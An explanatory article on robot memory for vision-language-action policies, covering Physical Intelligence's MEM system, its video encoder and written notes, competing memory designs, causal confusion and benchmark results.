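# Robot memory that learns from mistakes during deployment, and how such robots can be overseen

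## How a robot policy acts, and three ways experience can change it

Robot memory is stored information about what a robot has sensed and done, which its control software uses to choose later movements. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) noted in *MEM* that many leading models for robot control had no memory and chose each movement using only the latest camera images. At the company Physical Intelligence, they built a memory system called Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), which lets a robot keep track of a household job for up to fifteen minutes and adjust its movements after a failed attempt.

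Memory makes a robot more useful but harder to check. A manufacturer can test a robot before delivery, but those tests cover only part of what it may do if its behaviour depends on what happens to it afterwards. How much this matters depends largely on where the experience is stored. It may be kept in the model's input for the next few minutes, in a file that remains after the task ends, or in the model itself.

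### From camera image to movement

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses and the instruction it is given into movements. A modern policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. During deployment, the model is usually frozen, meaning its weights no longer change.

Most of the robots discussed here run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that outputs robot actions and is built on a model pre-trained on images and text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains the idea through RT-2, the Google model of July 2023 that gave the class its name. RT-2 received a camera image and a prompt, such as an instruction to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. It returned a short string of numbers that set the gripper's target position, angle and degree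 of opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. RT-2's knowledge of Taylor Swift came from the internet material in its pre-training, since she never appeared in the robot data.

Newer VLAs run the same loop but produce more movement per cycle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in up to four camera views, the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands that the robot carries out in order. Each chunk holds 50 commands, and most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers about one second of movement. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before a new chunk replaces the rest. The model therefore replans roughly two or three times a second.

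Robot policies produce commands in chunks because large models are slow. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that *π0*, an earlier model from the same company, took 73 milliseconds to compute one chunk from three camera images on a consumer graphics card. A robot running at 50 commands a second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, so a model that produced one command at a time could not keep up. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces chunking to an earlier system called ACT and gives the same reason for it, that one pass through the large model produces the commands for many control steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a much larger VLA, with 552 billion parameters, whose main network still runs once per chunk. Chunk length is a design choice, and in *Rho* (2026) both the length and the control rate are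 settings of the training recipe.

Executing commands in chunks can delay corrections. Black and colleagues had their robots execute 25 commands, half a second of motion, without using a new image. If an object slips early in that window, the robot can't correct for it until the next chunk.

Many VLAs generate a chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible movement. In training, developers mix a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction, in ten steps for π0, five for π0.7 and four for ScaleVLA. Because the noise is different each time, the same input can produce somewhat different movements.

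### Learning by imitation

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and developers then adjust the policy's weights to make it likely to produce the same movements from the same images. Specifically, they choose the weights that maximize the average of log π(A | o, g) over the recorded data, where π is the policy, A is the demonstrated chunk, o is what the robot sensed and g is the instruction. Lee reports that for RT-2, human operators steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. Black and colleagues trained π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data.

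An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish or timeout. In its plain form, imitation learning rewards resemblance to the recorded episodes, and the formula above does not measure whether the task succeeded. Skilled demonstrators seldom drop things, so their recordings contain little about what to do after a drop. Black and colleagues pointed out that a model trained only on high-quality demonstrations does not learn to recover from mistakes, because those demonstrations contain so few. They therefore added a broader, lower-quality collection to their own training data.

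This problem is generally called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Torne and colleagues give the example of putting a bowl in a cabinet. In a demonstration, a person picks up the bowl once and puts it away. A robot may fumble the same bowl three times, and by the third attempt it is in a situation that its training data barely covered.

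Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed episodes as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. In use, they always set the prompt to the top quality score and no mistakes. Training on more varied data helps by giving the model a wider range of behaviour, but it does not by itself let a robot remember what it tried ten seconds ago.

### Why a policy without memory repeats itself

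A policy without memory computes π(A | o, g) using only the current observation and instruction. Suppose the gripper closes on empty air just above a chopstick and the arm lifts away. The table looks the same as before, and the instruction and weights have not changed, so whatever made the failed grasp likely the first time makes it likely again. When Physical Intelligence tried this with a real chopstick, the model without memory tended to fail in the same way repeatedly.

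The output can vary between attempts because the policy starts from random noise. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), a paper on surgical robots, states that once the input, the weights and the solver settings are fixed, the starting noise alone determines the chunk. The range of likely movements therefore stays the same for the same input. A failed attempt may also nudge the object and change the picture a little. A policy without memory can therefore succeed by chance on a later attempt, but it cannot use its failures to rule anything out.

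The deeper difficulty is partial observability: a robot's sensors do not, at a given moment, reveal everything that matters for the next action. The standard example is an object in a closed drawer. Torne and colleagues had a person hide an object in one of four drawers while the robot's cameras were running, then asked the robot to fetch it without opening a wrong drawer. With all the drawers shut, the current image does not show which one holds the object. Their model without memory succeeded 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

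Remembering failures would help even a robot that did not see the object being hidden. Suppose the robot picks among the four drawers at random, with equal chances, closes each one after looking, and can keep trying. If it keeps no record of the drawers it has opened, it needs four tries on average, and about 32% of the time it fails to find the object in the first four. If it keeps a record and skips those drawers, it needs two and a half tries on average and never more than four. A trained policy without a record could do worse than random guessing, because it may strongly prefer one wrong drawer.

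Experiments with real feedback show a similar gap. In *MemBodied* (2026), a robot had to insert two batteries and use a meter to find the right orientation. The meter returned to rest after each test, so the next image no longer showed what the robot had tried. The robot was about equally good at getting both batteries in with memory (23 of 50 trials) and without it (20 of 50). In those trials, the robot without memory then made a median of four further attempts and finished 8 of 20, while the robot with memory usually needed one more attempt and finished 20 of 23. Memory did not improve the robot's grip, and 25 of the 30 failures with memory involved a dropped battery.

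The same problem can arise without a failed attempt. *ActiveArena* (2026) tested π0.5, a model without memory, on a task that required checking the colour on the back of an object and then sorting the object by that colour. Once the object was turned round again, the colour was out of view, and the robot kept inspecting the object without ever placing it.

### Three routes from experience to behaviour

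Experience can change a robot's behaviour through the model's input, a store outside the model, or the model's weights.

The quickest way is to put the recent past into the model's input during the episode. The policy then becomes π(A | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, g), where oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ are the last few observations. A failed grasp a few seconds ago can then alter the next chunk. Researchers call this in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour caused by what is in the model's input, with the weights unchanged. The history can also be text. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model could record that it had not secured an object, then issue an instruction to reopen the gripper and try again, although the developers had not written a separate recovery program.

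*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) edited the video history fed to a policy to test whether this input changes the policy's behavior. Masking one completed pick-and-place event lowered the policy's count by exactly one. Substituting footage from a different episode made the policy go for the target in that footage, with no change to any weight. This is good evidence that the input changes behavior, and it also shows that a wrong history can send a robot to the wrong object.

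History can do harm even when it is accurate. *MOON* (2026) studied simulated agents that follow spoken-style route directions, and compared keeping an agent's visual history after it strayed from the route with wiping it. Wiping gave a higher success rate at every history length tested, by 3.5 percentage points over keeping two steps and by 13.2 points over keeping everything. Removing only the images from after the wrong turn still did worse than wiping the whole history. These navigation results may not carry over to robot arms, but they suggest that starting afresh sometimes works better than careful editing, and it is easy to do with this kind of memory.

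An experience store is a collection of records or lessons kept outside the model that lasts from one episode to the next. Suppose a robot learns on Monday that a certain drawer sticks unless it lifts the handle, and its software saves a note. When the robot faces the same drawer on Thursday, the software performs retrieval, which means choosing the stored records most relevant to the present situation, and copies the note into the model's input. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. This is ordinary in-context adaptation, except that the experience behind it may be days old, and a bad note can keep doing damage until someone finds it.

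Deployment retraining means changing a model's weights with data that robots gather while in use. Because the experience changes the model itself, the robot doesn't need a separate record of it as input later. *π*0.6* (2025) is Physical Intelligence's main work on a VLA that improves from its own attempts. Ai and colleagues later added data from that model's practice to the training of π0.7. When they left out all the data from robots' autonomous test runs, the new model did worse at every task in the comparison, which covered espresso making, box building and laundry. Those runs came from the company's own experiments, so training on them is similar to deployment retraining but not a pure case of it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a commercial service that lets developers upload data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run the result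 on their own robots. Developers who upload data from robots at work would be using the service for deployment retraining.

| Route | What changes | How fast | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's input within one episode | Recent images or notes in the input; weights stay frozen | From one of the next action chunks, so within seconds | Until the material drops out of the input, or the episode ends | Clear the input or restart the episode |
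| Experience store | Records outside the model; weights stay frozen | As soon as the software retrieves the new record, usually in a later episode | Until someone deletes or replaces the record | Delete or correct the record |
| Deployment retraining | The weights | Only after data collection and a training run | Until another training run or a return to older weights | Load a saved copy of the earlier weights |

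The last column probably makes undoing a change look easier than it is. Deleting a record is easy, but someone must first work out which record is at fault. Loading old weights removes the fault, but also every improvement made since that copy was saved. It also doesn't change any later model that learned from the same data, as π0.7 learned from its predecessor's attempts.

### Earlier work

All three ideas predate today's VLAs. Recurrent policies, which Torne and colleagues count among the early attempts at robot memory, carried an internal state from one time step to the next, so past observations could influence present movements. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI published *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a way to learn from failures by relabelling them. If an arm pushed a puck to the wrong spot, the method stored the attempt as a successful example of reaching that spot, and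 training on such examples changed the weights. In 2023 Liu, Bahety and Song presented REFLECT, which turned a robot's sensor recordings into a text summary and asked a large language model to explain what had gone wrong, and a planner then used the explanation to correct the failure.

### Where MEM fits

MEM changes the policy's input within a single episode. It adds recent video and a running text summary of the job so far, and the weights stay frozen while the robot works. During training, the model learned to change its approach after a failure because the developers fine-tuned it on human corrections and left the failed attempt visible in its short-term memory. When a robot with MEM fails to open a refrigerator door and tries from the other side, it is applying that training to the failure it just recorded.

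Adding a history to a policy does not guarantee this result. Physical Intelligence warns of "causal confusion", in which memory strengthens misleading correlations in the demonstrations. For example, a policy may learn to copy its own previous movements, because in smooth human demonstrations the last movement is a good guide to the next. Torne and colleagues found no loss of performance on dexterous tasks that need no memory, which they credit largely to the variety of their training data.

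A robot running MEM as published starts each episode with no record of the last one. The paper's conclusion leaves to future work both extending memory beyond one episode, "to span weeks, months, or years of deployment", and building robots that learn continually in use.

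## Short-term memory of recent video

A robot wiping a window needs to know which part of the glass it wiped a few seconds ago, while one collecting ingredients for a recipe needs to know what it fetched ten minutes ago. Ten minutes of video in the model's input would cover both, but processing it would take far too long for a machine that has to keep moving. MEM, which Physical Intelligence released on March 3, 2026, therefore keeps recent events as video and older events as text.

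### A policy in two parts

MEM divides the policy along the same line. A high-level part chooses the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and updates the written notes. A low-level part turns that subtask and the recent video into movements. In terms of probabilities:

π(A, l′, m′ | H, m, g) ≈ π_high(l′, m′ | o, m, g) × π_low(A | O, l′, g)

The vertical bar means "given", and the symbols stand for the following:

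- g is the overall instruction, such as cleaning the kitchen.
- H is everything the robot has sensed since the episode began.
- o is the latest observation: the camera images and joint positions at this moment.
- O is the last K observations, including the latest one.
- m is the language memory, the running text summary, and m′ is the same summary after an update.
- l′ is the next subtask, in words.
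- A is the action chunk.

If both parts received all the available information, the product on the right would equal the left side exactly. It is an approximation because the high-level part has no old video and the low-level part has no notes. An event from five minutes ago can therefore influence the arm only through the wording of the subtask. If the notes omit that the refrigerator is open, the low-level part can't recover that fact unless a camera shows the door.

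The two parts also run at different speeds. Physical Intelligence says the model selects subtasks less often than movements, so one subtask remains active while the low-level part produces many chunks. Only the low-level part has to keep up with the moving arm, and it is the part that receives the video.

### Inside the video encoder

VLAs commonly process images with a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a vector, and refines the vectors through a stack of layers. Patches exchange information through attention. A layer multiplies each patch's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores how well one patch's query matches another patch's key, using the product q·k, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The first patch then takes in the sum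 of the values, using these weights. For example, the vector for a patch showing the tip of a chopstick can pick up information from the patch showing the gripper.

MEM's encoder extends this process to K frames from the same camera:

1. The encoder cuts every frame into n patches.
2. In each layer, patches attend to the other patches of their own frame, as they would in a network for single images.
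3. In every fourth layer, each patch also attends to the patches at the same position in the other frames. So that the network can tell old frames from new ones, the encoder first adds a time label e(t) to each vector, where t is 0 for the current frame and negative for past frames.
4. The encoder discards the vectors that belong to past frames and passes only those of the current frame to the main model.

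The last step discards the past frames' vectors, after attention across time has mixed information from them into the current frame's vectors. The main model therefore receives exactly as many image vectors as it would from a single frame. Because any information left only in the discarded vectors is lost, training rewards the encoder for carrying over whatever helps predict the next movement.

Although patches are compared across frames only at matching positions, a patch can use information from any part of any frame after a few layers. This is because the layers between these comparisons use attention within a frame to move information from one position to another. This mostly solves the problem of matching positions showing different things when objects move or when a camera on the robot's wrist moves with the arm.

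The video encoder adds no new learned parameters, because attention across time reuses the matrices that already produce q, k and v, and the time label is a fixed pattern of sine waves. Torne and colleagues could therefore start from the weights of an existing vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They chose the time label so that e(0) = 0, so the new encoder initially gives the same output as the old one when the input is a single frame. Training therefore begins from a network that already handles still images well.

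MEM handles past joint positions separately. The π0.6 model, on which MEM runs, takes the robot's current joint positions as text input. A series of past positions would take up a lot of space as text, so MEM uses a learned projection to convert the positions at each time step into a single vector. This projection is a small addition to the model.

### The cost of looking back

The obvious way to process a video is to let every patch in every frame attend to every other. With n patches in each of K frames, there are nK patches, so each layer makes (nK)² = n²K² comparisons. MEM's encoder makes n² comparisons within each frame. Where it also attends across time, it makes K² comparisons at each of the n positions, for a total of Kn² + nK².

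MEM takes in images of 448 by 448 pixels. If we assume each patch is 14 pixels wide, an image contains 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. For six frames, joint attention needs about 37.7 million comparisons per layer and the separated form needs about 6.3 million. For 18 frames, the figures are about 340 million and 19 million. With n patches per image and K frames, the separated form reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of nK/(n + K), which is close to K when there are many more patches than frames. These counts are for one camera, and MEM's robots have up to four.

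The encoder's work still grows roughly in proportion to the number of frames, but the load on the main model, which contains most of the parameters, stays constant. If the developers had passed every frame to the main model, it would have had to process 72 images for every chunk (18 frames from each of four cameras) instead of four.

These savings matter because a robot keeps moving while its model computes. If a hand moves at half a metre per second and the model takes 200 milliseconds to compute a chunk of commands, the hand will be 10 centimetres from where the picture showed it by the time the commands are ready. MEM's robots use real-time chunking, in which the arm carries out the rest of an older chunk while the model prepares the next one. This avoids stops and starts, but the new commands are still based on an old picture. A memory that doubled the computing time would make the robot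 slower to react to a slipping object, which is one of the situations where memory is supposed to help.

In the conference talk *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) gives two reasons why most robot policies lack memory. One is again speed, because longer histories require more computation in both training and use. The other is that policies with a history often perform worse.

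### How far back the video reaches

During pre-training, the model received six observations at a time, the current one and five earlier ones, spaced one second apart. The training data included human demonstrations, recordings of robots running earlier policies, human corrections, and tasks based on ordinary images and videos, such as captioning. In later training on particular tasks, Torne and colleagues extended the window to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds, or about one frame every three seconds.

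At that spacing, an event that lasts half a second can fall between two frames. The next frame will often still show the result, such as an object lying on its side, but it may not show the cause. The longest window is also short compared with many household jobs. In one test, a robot had to grill each side of a cheese sandwich for between 30 seconds and three minutes, and 54 seconds of video covers only the lower end of that range.

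Short-term video memory still helps within longer jobs. When Torne and colleagues removed it from a kitchen-cleaning robot, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate or wiping a surface, and sometimes continued indefinitely.

### Comparisons with simpler memories

Remembering video takes a lot of computation. To test whether something simpler would do, Torne and colleagues built two forms of memory that need less computation into the same π0.6 model and compared them with MEM's video encoder, with the written notes switched off.

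In pooled memory, the network encodes each past frame separately and averages the results into a single vector. This was enough for some simple tasks where the robot had to remember only a few bits, such as putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. Without any memory, the robot succeeded at this about half the time, because it was guessing whether to add another scoop. Pooling did poorly when the robot had to remember more. One such task was to place three mugs under a coffee machine one after another, without repeating any, while finished mugs stood at random places on the table. Another was to empty a grocery bag whose contents only the wrist camera could see. Averaging blurs together which objects were where, and a plain average also loses the order of events.

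The other alternative kept only the robot's past joint positions, which take up very little space and are a good record of what the robot did. But they are useless for remembering events in which the robot took no part. For example, when a person hides an object in one of four drawers, the arm doesn't move, so its joint positions are the same whichever drawer the person chose.

MEM was the only design that did well on all of these tasks, but each policy had only ten trials per task. If a policy's true success rate is 70%, the standard error is then about 14 percentage points. The experiment can show that a policy with memory beats one that guesses, but it is much weaker evidence about small differences between two working designs.

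Torne and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a model learns to use memory. They took a π0.6 model pre-trained without memory and added the video encoder only in the final training on each task. This model was noticeably worse at using past frames than the one trained with video throughout, even though both had been pre-trained on the same varied robot data. It still did better than pooled memory. MEM's advantage therefore comes partly from the encoder's design and partly from pre-training with video. A developer who adds this encoder to a finished policy would probably not get the full benefit.

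### Causal confusion

Torne and colleagues note that in many earlier projects, policies performed worse with a history than without one. A common explanation is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on misleading correlations.

Imitation learning encourages this error because it scores a policy on how closely it matches the demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator's arm continues its current movement in 98 of every 100 time steps and does something new, such as closing the gripper, in the other two. A policy that has information about its recent movements can match the demonstrator 98% of the time by continuing them, without using the cameras. But the task's success depends on the two steps it gets wrong. A policy without history has no earlier movement to copy, so it has to learn from the image when to close the gripper.

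Such a policy scores well in training, so the problem is hard to notice until the policy runs on the robot. If the arm hesitates, the history shows an arm at rest, and in the demonstrations an arm at rest usually stayed that way a little longer. The policy may then keep the arm still, which makes the next history look even more like a pause.

Torne also blames distribution shift and a shortage of data. Histories vary far more than single images do. If a scene could look ten different ways each second, independently of the second before, six seconds could unfold in a million ways. Real scenes are much more predictable, but demonstrations that cover most individual images may still cover only a small share of the sequences a robot will produce, particularly once it starts making mistakes.

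MEM seems to have avoided this damage on tasks that don't need memory, such as folding shirts, making a bed, clearing a table and building a cardboard box. Torne and colleagues largely credit their varied pre-training data, which contained good and bad attempts, fast and slow movements, and different control rates, along with internet videos. This is plausible because if the same past movement leads to different next movements in different episodes, copying no longer reliably predicts what the demonstrator will do, and the policy has to use other information.

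This explanation remains untested outside the developers' own data. Torne and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train the same encoder on a small, uniform set of demonstrations and check whether performance on the dexterous tasks suffered. Their comparison with late-added memory shows that broad pre-training helps a model use its history, but not that it prevents memory from harming performance. Other features of MEM may also have helped. The past frames in pre-training are one second apart, and only the current frame's vectors reach the main model, so the most recent movement is harder to infer from the video. However, the past joint positions go directly into the model, so part of the shortcut is still available.

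### Banks, recurrent memories and latent tokens

MEM's window has a fixed length, and when a frame drops out of it, MEM loses what the frame showed unless that information is in the notes. Other researchers have tried to keep visual information for longer without processing every frame again.

*MemoryVLA* (2025) uses a memory bank, a list of stored vectors from earlier in the task. Some vectors hold fine visual detail and others a more general summary of the situation. When the bank is full, the system merges neighbouring entries that resemble each other, so a long stretch in which little happens takes up little space. The part of the policy that generates movements receives relevant memories together with the current observation.

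A memory bank helps only if the robot retrieves the right entry, and the robot often searches using the current image, which may offer few clues. For example, if someone hid an object in one of four identical-looking closed drawers, an image of the closed drawers does little to help the robot retrieve the moment when the object was hidden. *ReMem-VLA* raises the related objection that similar-looking objects can mislead retrieval.

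*ReMem-VLA* (2026) replaces the search with recurrent memory, which the model rewrites as it goes. One set of learned vectors carries information from each frame to the next and serves as short-term memory, while a second set carries it from one action chunk to the next and serves as longer-term memory. The developers also train the model to predict past observations, to encourage it to keep visual detail. This memory stays the same size however long the task lasts, but an early detail is lost if any later rewrite drops it. In its developers' own tests, in simulation and on real robots, ReMem-VLA beat MemoryVLA by a large margin on tasks that depend on memory.

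*LaMem-VLA* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) returns to stored entries but feeds them into a different part of the model. The system has two stores, each with room for 16 entries. The short-term store holds compressed image vectors. The long-term store holds the model's internal vectors for its planned actions, which reflect how far the task has progressed. Despite its name, the long-term store covers only the current task. When a store overflows, the system averages the two most similar neighbouring entries. Before each chunk, the system builds a query from the current image and the instruction, selects the eight closest entries from each store, and condenses them into eight short-term and four long-term vectors. It places these before the image and the instruction in the model's input, so the whole model can use them. Qu and colleagues argue that in earlier designs, memory reached only the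 part that produces the actions, after the main model had finished its work.

Retrieving more entries did not always help. In one simulated test, the success rate rose from 66.7% with two entries from each store to 73.9% with eight, then fell to 71.8% with twelve.

Researchers have not settled on one approach. Wang, Shi and colleagues' NativeMEM system compresses each past frame from each camera to a single vector, which lets a policy keep more than 160 frames. They report an average success rate of 98.7% in their own tests on real robots. *LTM* (2026) gives the policy a record of observed changes in the scene from one moment to another, without using a separate reasoning model or written notes.

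### What the benchmarks measure

Published scores for these systems are high, but many of them come from tests that require little memory. Two common ones are SimplerEnv-Bridge, a simulation of four short tasks, and LIBERO, a simulated collection of longer and more varied ones. Qu and colleagues give these average success rates:

| Model | Memory | SimplerEnv-Bridge | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | None | 57.3% | 93.2% |
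| π0 | None | 69.2% | 94.2% (four of five suites, with extra sensor inputs) |
| MemoryVLA | Memory bank | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| LaMem-VLA | Two stores, condensed into the input | 73.9% | 97.6% |

The four SimplerEnv-Bridge tasks are putting a spoon on a towel, putting a carrot on a plate, stacking a cube and putting an eggplant in a basket. The current image generally shows what the robot needs to know for each task, so it is unsurprising that π0, which has no memory, comes close to the systems with memory. Each model had 24 attempts at each task, or 96 in total, so LaMem-VLA's lead over MemoryVLA amounts to two successes.

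An experiment on LaMem-VLA's own parts leads to a similar conclusion. Without memory, the model scored 57.3% on the same test. Supplying memory only to the part that produces actions raised the score to 71.9%, and placing memory in the main model's input raised it to 73.9%. Almost 15 of the nearly 17 points therefore came from having memory in any form, although Qu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way their model integrates memory. Some of the gain may not involve remembering, since the additional trained components could simply produce steadier movements.

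These results complicate the account of causal confusion. Qu and colleagues trained on only 50 demonstrations per LIBERO task, which were far less varied than Physical Intelligence's data, and memory still improved performance. Either varied data is not always necessary, or the harm from causal confusion does not show up in simulated tasks that closely resemble the training demonstrations. The team had not yet tested the system on real robots.

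Researchers designed the simulated benchmark RoboMME to test memory more directly. Its 16 tasks include keeping track of cubes that swap places, picking out a cube that the simulation highlighted only briefly, and repeating a movement that the robot has just watched. RSI-Bench's *Embodied Memory*, quoting the benchmark's paper, reports that π0.5 succeeded in 17.93% of attempts without memory and that the best version with memory succeeded in 44.51%. Both scores are much lower than those on LIBERO, where models without any memory score above 90%.

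## Long-term memory in written notes and selected images

MEM's video window covers at most 54 seconds, but cleaning a kitchen can take a robot fifteen minutes. At one frame per second from four cameras, fifteen minutes of video is 3,600 images. A sentence or two can often record everything the robot still needs from them, such as that it has already washed the blue plate and that a cabinet door is still open. MEM keeps these facts in its written notes, the language memory.

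### How the notes change during a task

When the high-level part of MEM's policy chooses a subtask, it also updates its note, which becomes part of its input the next time it chooses one. Earlier robot systems also had one part that chose subtasks and another that moved the arm, but Torne and colleagues present the self-written note as new.

In the team's example, a robot is putting dishes away. Its first note reads "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter." The robot then picks up a bowl, and the second note adds this to the first. The published example ends there, but the team's rules for summarizing suggest that once the bowl is in the cabinet too, a third note could be as short as "I placed a plate and a bowl in the cabinet," because the move to the counter and the grasp no longer matter.

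If the cabinet is closed, the cameras show neither dish, and the note is the robot's only long-term record of them. Because each note replaces the last, a poor rewrite can erase that record. The model can also leave the note unchanged, and it has to learn during training when to do so.

### How the developers make the training notes

People who demonstrate a task don't write notes along the way, so the developers generate them afterwards:

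1. They start with a recorded episode and its sequence of subtask instructions, such as "pick up bowl".
2. They give these instructions to an ordinary large language model, with a mark showing whether each subtask succeeded or failed.
3. The language model summarizes whatever later steps still need, and removes or merges the rest.
4. The developers attach each summary to the matching point in the episode and train the high-level part to produce it.

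For example, the language model can write "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet" instead of listing a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl. Shorter notes make the policy faster. They also reduce distribution shift, because they have fewer ways to differ from the notes in training.

The language model that writes these summaries works from the subtask instructions, so its notes mostly cover what the instructions mention. Suppose the robot opens a drawer to get a masher and a camera also catches a whisk. No subtask mentions the whisk, so the training note probably won't either, and training does little to teach the robot to record such things. Merging details also loses information. If a later step calls for the yellow bowl, a note about three bowls doesn't identify it.

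The success and failure marks exist only in the training data. When the robot is working, the model must judge from sensor input whether a subtask has succeeded, and a wrong judgement can go directly into the next note.

### Recipes and kitchen cleaning

Torne and colleagues tested the notes on two long jobs. In the first, the robot had to fetch everything needed for a recipe. The prompt for mashed potatoes told it to move a pot to the sink, take potatoes, butter and milk from the refrigerator, and get a masher from a particular drawer. The robot earned one point for each item it put in the right place, and most recipes were worth six or seven points. The team trained the model on 42 recipes and tested it on five of them, in kitchens and with objects that were not in the training data, so the test did not measure whether the model could handle new recipes. The prompt also gave the location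 of every item, so the robot needed memory mainly to keep track of what it had fetched and which doors it had opened.

In the second job, the robot had to clean a kitchen by wiping and drying the counter, putting food in the refrigerator, putting away clean dishes and washing dirty ones. It earned one point per subtask, and an average episode had about eight subtasks. Some of what the robot needs to know is hard to see in a single image, such as whether it has washed both sides of a plate.

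The π0.6 model without memory did poorly at both jobs, and the full MEM system did much better. Removing either the video or the notes lowered the scores. Without notes, the robot had no record of earlier recipe steps or of doors it had left open.

Each policy made ten attempts at each recipe, for a total of 50 recipe attempts, and ten at cleaning. That is enough to detect a large effect from removing a memory, but too few to judge reliably which of the two memories matters more. The scores also give partial credit, so a high average does not mean the robot usually finished the whole job.

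### Why a list of past instructions did worse

A simpler written memory keeps every subtask instruction the robot has issued, in order, up to a maximum length. Torne and colleagues found that this worked significantly worse than the summaries. They attribute this to distribution shift. For example, "pick up bowl" appears once in the list from a skilled demonstration, but three times in the list from a robot that misses the bowl twice.

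Such repeats are common even for a fairly reliable robot. If each of eight subtasks succeeds on the first try 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all eight without a repeat is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. More than half of the robot's episodes would then produce a kind of list that the demonstrations rarely contain.

A list of instructions also doesn't show what happened. It contains "pick up bowl" whether or not the gripper closed on the bowl. In his conference talk, Torne calls this kind of memory physically inaccurate. MEM's note stays the same until the robot has the bowl, so after two misses it still looks like a note from a demonstration without misses.

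The comparison doesn't show whether leaving out failures made the summaries better, because the summaries are also shorter than the list and describe results instead of orders. To separate these effects, the team would need to test a summary that also briefly mentions failed attempts.

Leaving failures out also conflicts with the team's own view that a robot needs long-term memory to know, among other things, "which subtask has repeatedly failed". In MEM, a failed attempt remains only in the video, for less than a minute. If a robot fails to open a stuck drawer and returns to it after five minutes of other work, it has no record of the earlier attempts. An investigator who later reads its notes won't find one either. If the robot instead stays at the drawer, the high-level part keeps receiving the same note and nearly the same image, so it will probably keep choosing the same subtask. This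 helps when another try is likely to work, but a robot also needs some way to give up.

### Writing failures down

By contrast, *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, an August 2026 paper from Fudan University, describes notes that can include failures the robot has observed. The system uses two separately trained models. PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, writes the notes and subtasks, and a version of π0.5 turns each subtask into chunks of 30 commands. The notes also include the robot's next planned action. In one example, the robot has moved to a radio and is going to pick it up. PaliGemma keeps details such as an object's colour and location in the notes until the robot has finished with that object, then shortens them.

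A note that the object is not secure can lead the robot to reopen its gripper and try again. Unlike a list that repeats "pick up bowl" three times, the note describes the present state of the task and can be replaced in the next rewrite, so it may cause less distribution shift. However, the robot can know that a grasp has failed without knowing how to grasp better, and the recovery described is another attempt at the same thing.

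The evidence for this recovery is thin: it comes from the robot's logs, with no count of how often recovery happened or worked. The real robot's task was to put a block on a plate, with 25 demonstrations for training. The policy with notes placed the block in 11 of 20 test trials, and plain π0.5 placed it in 10 of 20.

The simulated tests showed larger gains, mainly in keeping the steps in order. In one, the robot had to pick up a radio, press its button and put it down. Without notes, the robot could skip the button press. With notes, the average success rate across the four stages rose from 30% to 40%. The notes identified the right step, but the robot still pressed the button successfully in only 10% of attempts.

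In a package-sorting task, adding notes raised the average across the six stages from 41.7% to 63.9%. All the gain came in the first three stages, and the package reached the final bin in 25% of attempts with or without notes. When the robot had to place four packages in turn for scanning, plain π0.5 never got past the second, while the version with notes placed all four in 12.5% of attempts. The Fudan researchers do not report confidence intervals for these simulations.

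They also acknowledge that reliable recovery will require training data in which failures are labelled and followed by successful corrections. Their training notes came from expert episodes and described completed skills and the next intention, so it is unclear how often the model would correctly recognize a failure. Nobody has yet compared notes with and without failures on the same robot and tasks.

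### A student test with an off-the-shelf model

Musson and Laurent (2026), in *Compressed Memory via LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried MEM-style notes without Physical Intelligence's data. The project was coursework for a Stanford class, done entirely in simulation, so it is only a small outside check. They trained a small set of weights added to Qwen3-VL-4B, a publicly available vision-language model, so that it would write subtasks and notes. A frozen π0.5 model moved the arm. As in MEM, a larger language model wrote the training notes from past subtasks, with a 50-word limit in the simplest version.

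They tested four versions on seven of the 16 RoboMME tasks, with 30 episodes per task. The versions had average success rates between 37.9% and 41.7%, compared with 32.1% for a similar model without notes. The whole improvement came from one task, in which the robot must swing a cube back and forth a set number of times. The notes raised success on that task from 5% to between 67% and 97%. Averaged across the other six tasks, all four versions did slightly worse than the model without notes.

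Counting suits text because a single word can hold the total. In one successful episode, the robot had to place a cube on a target three times, and its notes went from "once" to "twice" to "three times". Text did badly when objects moved or disappeared from view. No version ever stopped a moving cube on a target after a given number of passes. When cups covered the cubes and then changed places, none of the four versions succeeded in more than 3% of attempts.

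Musson and Laurent also tried a second note that described where objects were. This raised success at picking out a briefly highlighted cube from 7% to 37% in the version with simple subtasks, but lowered success on the swinging task from 97% to 73%.

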